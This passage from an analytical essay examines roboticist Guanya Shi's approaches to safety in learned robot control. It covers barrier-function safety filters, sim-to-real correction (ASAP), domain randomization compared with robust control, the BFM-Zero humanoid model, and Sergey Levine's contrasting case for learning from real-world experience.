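A few months earlier, Shi and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had built a filter that does come with a proof. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) deals with robots whose dynamics change while they are running, such as a model car that starts to drag a chair. One network uses the car's recent states and commands to summarize the current conditions in a short code, which serves much the same purpose as Neural-Fly's wind coefficients. The policy uses the code to adapt its driving, and a learned model of the dynamics uses it to predict the next state, x̂′, for any command.

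The filter then chooses the command closest to the policy's proposal for which

h(x̂′) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x) + ε.

Here h is a barrier function and η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the car may use at most a tenth of its remaining safety margin in one step. The extra margin ε allows for prediction errors.

The theorem guarantees that a car that starts in the safe set will never leave it, provided ε exceeds the largest possible combined effect of the learning errors. It assumes a known bound on the dynamics model's error for every state, command and condition, and another on the error in the code. The true dynamics and the learned model must both be Lipschitz continuous, so that a small error in the code cannot cause a huge error in the prediction. The theorem also assumes that some available command satisfies the inequality, which may be false for a car already heading fast towards an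 obstacle.

The bounds are the same kind of assumption as in Neural-Lander's proof. Xiao and colleagues concede that exact error bounds are hard to obtain and suggest estimating ε statistically from real driving data. This is practical, but it doesn't give the worst-case bound the theorem requires.

The team tested the method on a car one tenth of full size, which had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle of the room. They trained the models on 20 million simulated steps, then fine-tuned them on 0.1 per cent as much real data, collected while the car drove in circles with nothing attached. The baseline is an adaptive policy with no filter, trained with a penalty for collisions. The table gives the percentage of safe runs.

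| Car | Baseline | Filter, no fine-tuning | Filter, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging nothing | 25 | 34 | 75 |
| Dragging a box | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Dragging a chair | 25 | 45 | 100 |

The "300% increase in safety rate" reported in the paper's abstract is true of the chair but not of the other two cases. On average, the fine-tuned system was safe about 2.7 times as often as the baseline. Fine-tuning made the model's predictions roughly ten times more accurate, and the gain in safety supports the theory that the filter should improve as the model's errors shrink.

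The car that dragged nothing had the worst result. It was unsafe in a quarter of its runs, even though the team had collected the real data with the car in that same setup. The theorem permits no violations, so at least one of its conditions must have failed on the real car. The proof is sound for the model, but it did not guarantee this car's safety.

### Newer filters on legged and humanoid robots

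In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) describe the same two weaknesses. They write that learned filters such as the one in *Agile But Safe* remain vulnerable in situations outside their training data. They also argue that the guarantees of barrier functions depend on an accurate model, and that an unmodelled contact with the ground or an object can easily break those guarantees for walking robots.

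An experiment on a humanoid 1.8 metres tall shows how much a safety filter depends on its error bound. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used a barrier function that treats the difference between a simple model and the real robot as a bounded disturbance. They proved that the robot stays inside a safe set enlarged slightly, by an amount that depends on the disturbance and on a parameter the designer chooses. An operator then steered the robot's hand towards a box. With a cautious parameter, the filter kept the hand clear every time. With a looser parameter in the same filter, the hand crossed the safety boundary in all three trials, and the simplified shapes that represented the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 centimetres. Lee and colleagues found the safe setting by conservative tuning.

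Both of Shi's filters search for a safe action and assume that one exists, but sometimes none does, for example after a hard push. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a 29-joint humanoid's safety filter to look for the least harmful action in such cases. Harm here means entering a space reserved for a person, so a fall does not count as unsafe. In simulated walking, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.4 to 99.95 per cent, or about two violations in 4,096 runs, while keeping 97 per cent of the unfiltered policy's task score. A much simpler barrier-function filter was equally safe but had a lower task score.

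When the simulation pushed the robot at the start of each run, the learned filter's safety rate dropped to 85.5 per cent, while the unfiltered policy's was 21.5 per cent. The robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. Zhang and colleagues state that their controller has no formal guarantee. They demonstrated it on a physical humanoid but did not measure how often it was safe.

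## Did his position change with humanoids and general-purpose robot models?

Shi's statements about safety have changed less than his methods. At Carnegie Mellon, he has worked largely on humanoids. His group trains the robots' policies in simulation, usually without a stability proof, which is very different from his earlier drone work.

In the abstract of an October seminar, *Building Generalist Robots with Agility via Learning and Control*, Shi (2024) named two challenges for general-purpose robots. They are "breadth", the variety of tasks and environments a robot can handle, and "depth", how well it carries out each task, which he equates with agility. The first half of the talk presented humanoids trained end to end in simulation. The second half covered the limitations of that approach and how adding control can improve "safety, efficiency, and adaptability". Three years after calling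 end-to-end methods often unreliable, Shi was using them himself and still thought control theory could make them safer.

The tension in this abstract is between breadth and agility, since a policy that specialises in one jump will usually jump better than one that can do everything. Shi appears never to have described a trade-off between agility and safety in foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and used for many tasks. *Agile But Safe* described a trade-off between speed and safety for one running policy on a four-legged robot.

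In his May 2025 abstract for *Structured and Adaptive Real2Sim2Real RL for Humanoid Whole-Body Control and Loco-Manipulation*, Shi asked for "robust and precise" control with agility and did not mention safety. However, the abstract is short, and his slides from the same year do mention safety.

### Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0

Sim-to-real usually means training a policy in a simulator, then running it on a physical robot. In his 2025 slides, Shi uses the term for any control that relies on a model of the robot, and says control engineers have been doing it for decades. He sorts the methods into four stages.

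| Stage | Model of the robot | When the robot's decisions are worked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Simplified, such as an inverted pendulum | While it moves |
| 2.0 | Full simulator | Beforehand, by reinforcement learning |
| 3.0 | Full simulator corrected with real data | Beforehand, by reinforcement learning with added structure |
| 4.0 | Better models, possibly learned ones | Both beforehand and while it moves |

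Stage 1.0 is model predictive control. More than a hundred times a second, a planner uses a simplified model of the robot to predict what it would do under various commands, then executes the start of the best plan. This involves no pretraining, so the planner computes each step from scratch, however long the robot has been walking. Shi calls this "fascinating (but also foolish)", though he changed "foolish" to "strange" in the 2026 version of the slide. His group's DIAL-MPC, which he numbers 1.5, plans with a full simulator, but he concedes that it is slow and needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state.

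He is just as critical of stage 2.0, which produced most of his own humanoid results. The gap between simulation and reality is large and hard to measure. Engineers have to tune rewards and training conditions by hand, and they struggle to build in known physics. The method also needs a great many trials. His slide lists "unsafe" without explanation. It also lists "no online reasoning", because the policy is frozen once training ends. Shi wants a robot that reasons both before and during a movement, whereas reinforcement learning does only the first and classical control only the second.

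The slides give several examples of added structure. FALCON, a system for humanoids that carry and pull heavy things, has separate policies for the upper and lower body. Each policy has its own rewards, but both receive readings from the whole body. During training, the simulator pulls on the robot's hands, but never harder than the robot's motors could resist. On a jumping four-legged robot, a learned policy decides how the centre of mass should move, and a conventional optimiser computes the forces the feet must apply. The last example is *Agile But Safe*, under the heading "Hierarchical RL and Safe Control Layer".

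Structure serves a different purpose in the 2025 slides than in the thesis, where it both improved performance and made a proof possible. The stated goal of structured reinforcement learning is now to make the optimization problem smoother, so that training is less likely to settle on a bad policy that happens to score well in the simulator. Shi mentions guarantees only when he looks back at the drones, and he handles safety in a separate layer.

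### A correction to actions instead of forces

Shi doubts that Neural-Lander's method suits humanoids, where it would mean training a network on real data to learn the forces missing from the simulator. The network would have to be accurate across a huge range of movements, which takes a lot of real data. It would also need heavy regularization, meaning limits on what it can learn, so that the simulator and network together still made physical sense. And reinforcement learning would exploit the network's errors.

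The last reason is the biggest difference from the drones. Neural-Lander's controller was a fixed formula, so an error in the predicted force only pushed the drone a little off course. Reinforcement learning instead searches through millions of trials for anything that raises the score. If the network wrongly predicts an upward push at some odd ankle angle, the policy may learn to jump by moving the ankle to that angle, and will then fail on the real robot.

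Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, a paper Shi co-wrote, corrected the robot's actions instead. They first trained a policy in simulation to copy a human movement from video, such as a footballer's jumping celebration. They ran it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall, and recorded each state s and action a. When they replayed the same actions in the simulator, the simulated robot drifted away from the recording. They then trained a second network, Δa, to adjust the actions so that the simulated robot stayed close to the real one. This gives a corrected simulator,

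s′ = f_sim(s, a + Δa(s, a)),

in which they trained the original policy further. The final policy runs on the real robot without Δa.

Shi illustrates this with a motor that is 80 per cent as strong in reality as in the simulator. The network learns Δa = −0.2a, which makes the simulated motor equally weak. A policy that needs 40 newton-metres from the motor then learns to command 50. If the motor cannot deliver 40, the policy has to find another way to make the movement while it is still in simulation. Every correction passes through the simulator's physics, so Δa cannot add a force that has no physical source. For the same reason, it cannot represent an effect that the joints could not produce, such as a gust of wind.

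The team's comparison between two simulators supports Shi's doubts about learned dynamics. They trained policies in one simulator and treated the other as "reality". After a one-second replay, the average position error was 81 millimetres with no correction, 68 with a learned dynamics model and 38 with ASAP. When they fine-tuned policies for the hardest movements, those trained with the learned dynamics model succeeded in 67 per cent of cases, while those trained with no correction or with ASAP succeeded every time. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to overfitting.

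The results on the real robot are more modest. The position error fell by 18 per cent for a kick, from 61 to 50 millimetres, and by 30 per cent, from 159 to 112 millimetres, for a basketball player's one-legged celebration that was not in the correction network's training data. The paper's conclusion, by contrast, cites a reduction of "up to 52.7%". The team had planned to correct all 23 joints, which would have taken more than 400 recorded clips. But the movements overheated the motors and two robots broke during data collection, so the team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints.

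ASAP makes the simulator more accurate, but it doesn't resolve two of Shi's complaints about stage 2.0. The policy is still frozen when it runs, and nothing bounds how far the robot may stray. ASAP proposes "damage-aware" policies as future work.

### Is domain randomization really robust control?

In his 2026 Stanford lecture, Shi presents two other ways of coping with an inaccurate simulator and connects each to control theory. The simulator can be written as x′ = f_sim(x, u, e), where e stands for conditions such as the robot's mass or the floor's friction. In *domain randomization*, the simulator varies e at random during training, and a single policy has to work for all the values. Shi calls this "essentially, robust control". In *learning to adapt*, the policy takes e into account and changes its behavior accordingly, which he calls "essentially, adaptive control". He adds that an engineer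 can combine the two.

The comparison is fair with respect to the methods' purpose. Robust control also looks for one controller that copes with a range of conditions, and it has a similar drawback, because a controller that must tolerate all of them tends to be cautious. Gao and colleagues likewise say that domain randomization can sacrifice agility.

The proofs are another matter. If J(π, e) is the score of policy π under conditions e, domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average score,

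max_π E_e[J(π, e)],

while a standard form of robust control looks for the best worst case,

max_π min_e J(π, e).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely floors. Policy A scores 100 on 999 of them and falls on the last, scoring 0. Policy B scores 95 on every floor. Domain randomization would select A for its higher average, 99.9, while robust control would select B for its higher worst-case score. A large penalty for falling would narrow the difference between the two methods, but better performance on other floors could still offset a rare fall during training.

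Randomization can give an engineer a statistical bound on a policy's failure rate. If a policy completes 3,000 randomly drawn trials without a fall, its true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds only for conditions drawn in the same way, which may not include those in the real world. Shi distinguishes wrong parameters, such as mass, from effects that the simulator omits, such as complex aerodynamics. Varying the mass does not account for a missing effect. The guarantees of robust control also hold only within the range it assumes.

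The gap is wider for learning to adapt. The real robot has no direct access to e, so the usual method first trains a "teacher" policy that can read e from the simulator. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only what the real robot can sense, such as the recent history of its joints. The student may infer from a few slips that the floor is icy. But its network is fixed, and no theorem shows that its inference will settle on the right answer or that inference and control will be stable together. Neural-Fly's update rule included a term for that purpose. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* gave a proof for a policy of this kind, but only through its filter.

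The LeCAR Lab's research page more cautiously calls domain randomization and robust control "closely related concepts" and says the lab wants to build unified frameworks for such pairs. In the lecture, Shi draws the analogy without proving it. He also leaves out the 2025 list that included "unsafe" and the slide on the safe control layer, and he now uses *Agile But Safe* as an example of domain randomization. The lecture was a broad survey for students, so these omissions are weak evidence that he changed his mind.

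### BFM-Zero

Shi's group built its general-purpose model, BFM-Zero, with Meta (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The model is a single policy that controls the 29 joints of a Unitree G1 and can copy a motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward that the user specifies after training. Each request is converted into a list of 256 numbers, z, which serves as a prompt.

Two networks, B and F, make this possible. B turns any robot state into 256 numbers. F takes the present state, an action and a prompt, and predicts where the robot will go from there. The product F·B(s′) indicates how much time the robot will spend near state s′. For a new reward r, the prompt z is the average of r(s)·B(s) over a large set of recorded states. The total reward the robot can expect is then approximately F·z. Training has already taught the policy to make F·z large for many prompts, so it needs no further training for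 this one.

A third network handles safety and, according to the paper, "imposes safety and physical feasibility constraints". It predicts the sum of six penalties, which the robot receives for approaching a joint's limit, changing commands abruptly, touching its own body, tilting its feet, rolling its ankles and letting its feet slip. Training adds this sum, with a small weight, to the task score and to a score for moving like a human. A control theorist would not call these penalties constraints, because the policy can incur a penalty if it gains enough elsewhere. None of them concerns a person or an obstacle, and the paper contains no stability proof or safety filter.

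The penalties still matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues removed them, the real robot became highly unstable, although the scores in simulation hardly changed and in some cases improved. They conclude that simulation scores cannot always predict how the robot will behave, which makes it hard to certify a humanoid by simulated trials alone. BFM-Zero's training randomised masses, friction and sensor noise and gave the robot random pushes, but on six movements that the team measured on the real robot, the average tracking error was still 42 per cent larger than in the randomised simulator.

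The model can also fail when the robot's body changes. With a 4-kilogram weight fixed to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg and hit something within five seconds. The team then searched for a better prompt without changing the networks, and the robot stood for more than 15 seconds. This is a small step towards the online reasoning that Shi found missing in stage 2.0, but the search is a separate procedure that the policy does not start by itself during a fall.

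When the university announced the system, Shi told Lindahl (2025), in *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, that humanoids working around people must "recover from unexpected events gracefully and safely". Tonghe Zhang, one of the researchers who tested the robot, said that other humanoids "panic and flail violently" when they lose their balance, which endangers anyone nearby. BFM-Zero's robot took a few running steps after a hard push, and when it did fall, it got up smoothly. The team reports these tests as demonstrations and does not say how often recovery failed.

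This is a looser idea of safety than the one in the thesis, where a safe robot never leaves a set of acceptable states. A humanoid that people push and kick will sometimes fall whatever its controller does, so a gentle fall is a sensible goal. But a robot that usually recovers gracefully can still hurt someone.

Other researchers are trying to add the stricter kind of safety back to general controllers. A 2026 episode of the podcast RoboPapers discusses HANDOFF, in which Lizhi Yang commands a humanoid's learned controller through only ten numbers and uses control barrier functions to keep the robot safe around people. Filtering ten numbers is far easier than filtering 29 joints, and this design resembles the safe control layer in Shi's 2025 slides. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* finds very few techniques for interpreting, aligning or controlling robot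 foundation models.

### The case for learning on the job

Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, thinks reliability will come mainly from general models and real experience. His company starts with a network trained on images and text, adds a part that produces movements, and trains the model on data from people operating robots by remote control. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that robots using such models could soon do a few useful jobs, collect data while doing them, and improve. His median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years.

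On safety, Levine argues that most household mistakes do little harm. A teenager learning to drive needs supervision, but a child can wash dishes alone, because a broken plate isn't serious and the child learns from it. A robot that folds a shirt badly can see the result and try again. He accepts that some tasks are safety-critical, and for those he relies on common sense. A model trained on a lot of text can roughly predict what happens on a slippery floor without the robot having to fall on one first.

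He also reports skills nobody planned. When a laundry robot picked up two shirts by accident, it threw the second back into the bin, and it did the same whenever someone dropped an extra item on the table. He thinks simulation becomes useful once a model has learned from real data what matters. Simulated experience lets a robot practice but adds no new information about the world.

In his thesis, Shi also accepted that some robots' mistakes do little harm. The disagreement is over which robots this applies to. A humanoid that falls can injure someone or destroy itself, and two robots broke in ASAP while practicing violent movements in the real world. Common sense is not enough to prevent such failures either. It can give a robot a reason to slow down on a wet floor, but it can't determine how much force the robot's left foot can take there, and Levine himself says that these models do not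 supply expert behavior. However, a stability proof would not have determined what the laundry robot should do with the second shirt.

In his 2025 slides, Shi concedes a good deal to Levine's side. He opens by calling teleoperation and learning from videos "really promising", with Physical Intelligence as an example. For arm and hand work, he says, a person can demonstrate the right action and a simple controller can carry it out accurately. He thinks whole-body agility is different. Nobody can steer a humanoid through a basketball player's fadeaway jump by remote control, and the player himself could not list his joint angles. Shi suspects that teleoperation captures little of this fast, automatic kind of skill, so the robot has to learn it in a simulator.

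Levine and Shi are closer on how the parts should fit together. Levine expects complex reasoning to run slowly while simpler reactions run fast beside it, which is similar to Shi's layers. Shi has since worked on both sides of the distinction he drew. The LeCAR Lab's list of selected publications includes, for 2026, more than 3,500 hours of teleoperated robot data that he helped to release, and a system in which coding agents improve a robot's policy through real trials until it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The list describes Neural-Lander, from 2019, as "provably stable", but none of its sixteen one-line summaries for 2026 mentions safety or a guarantee.
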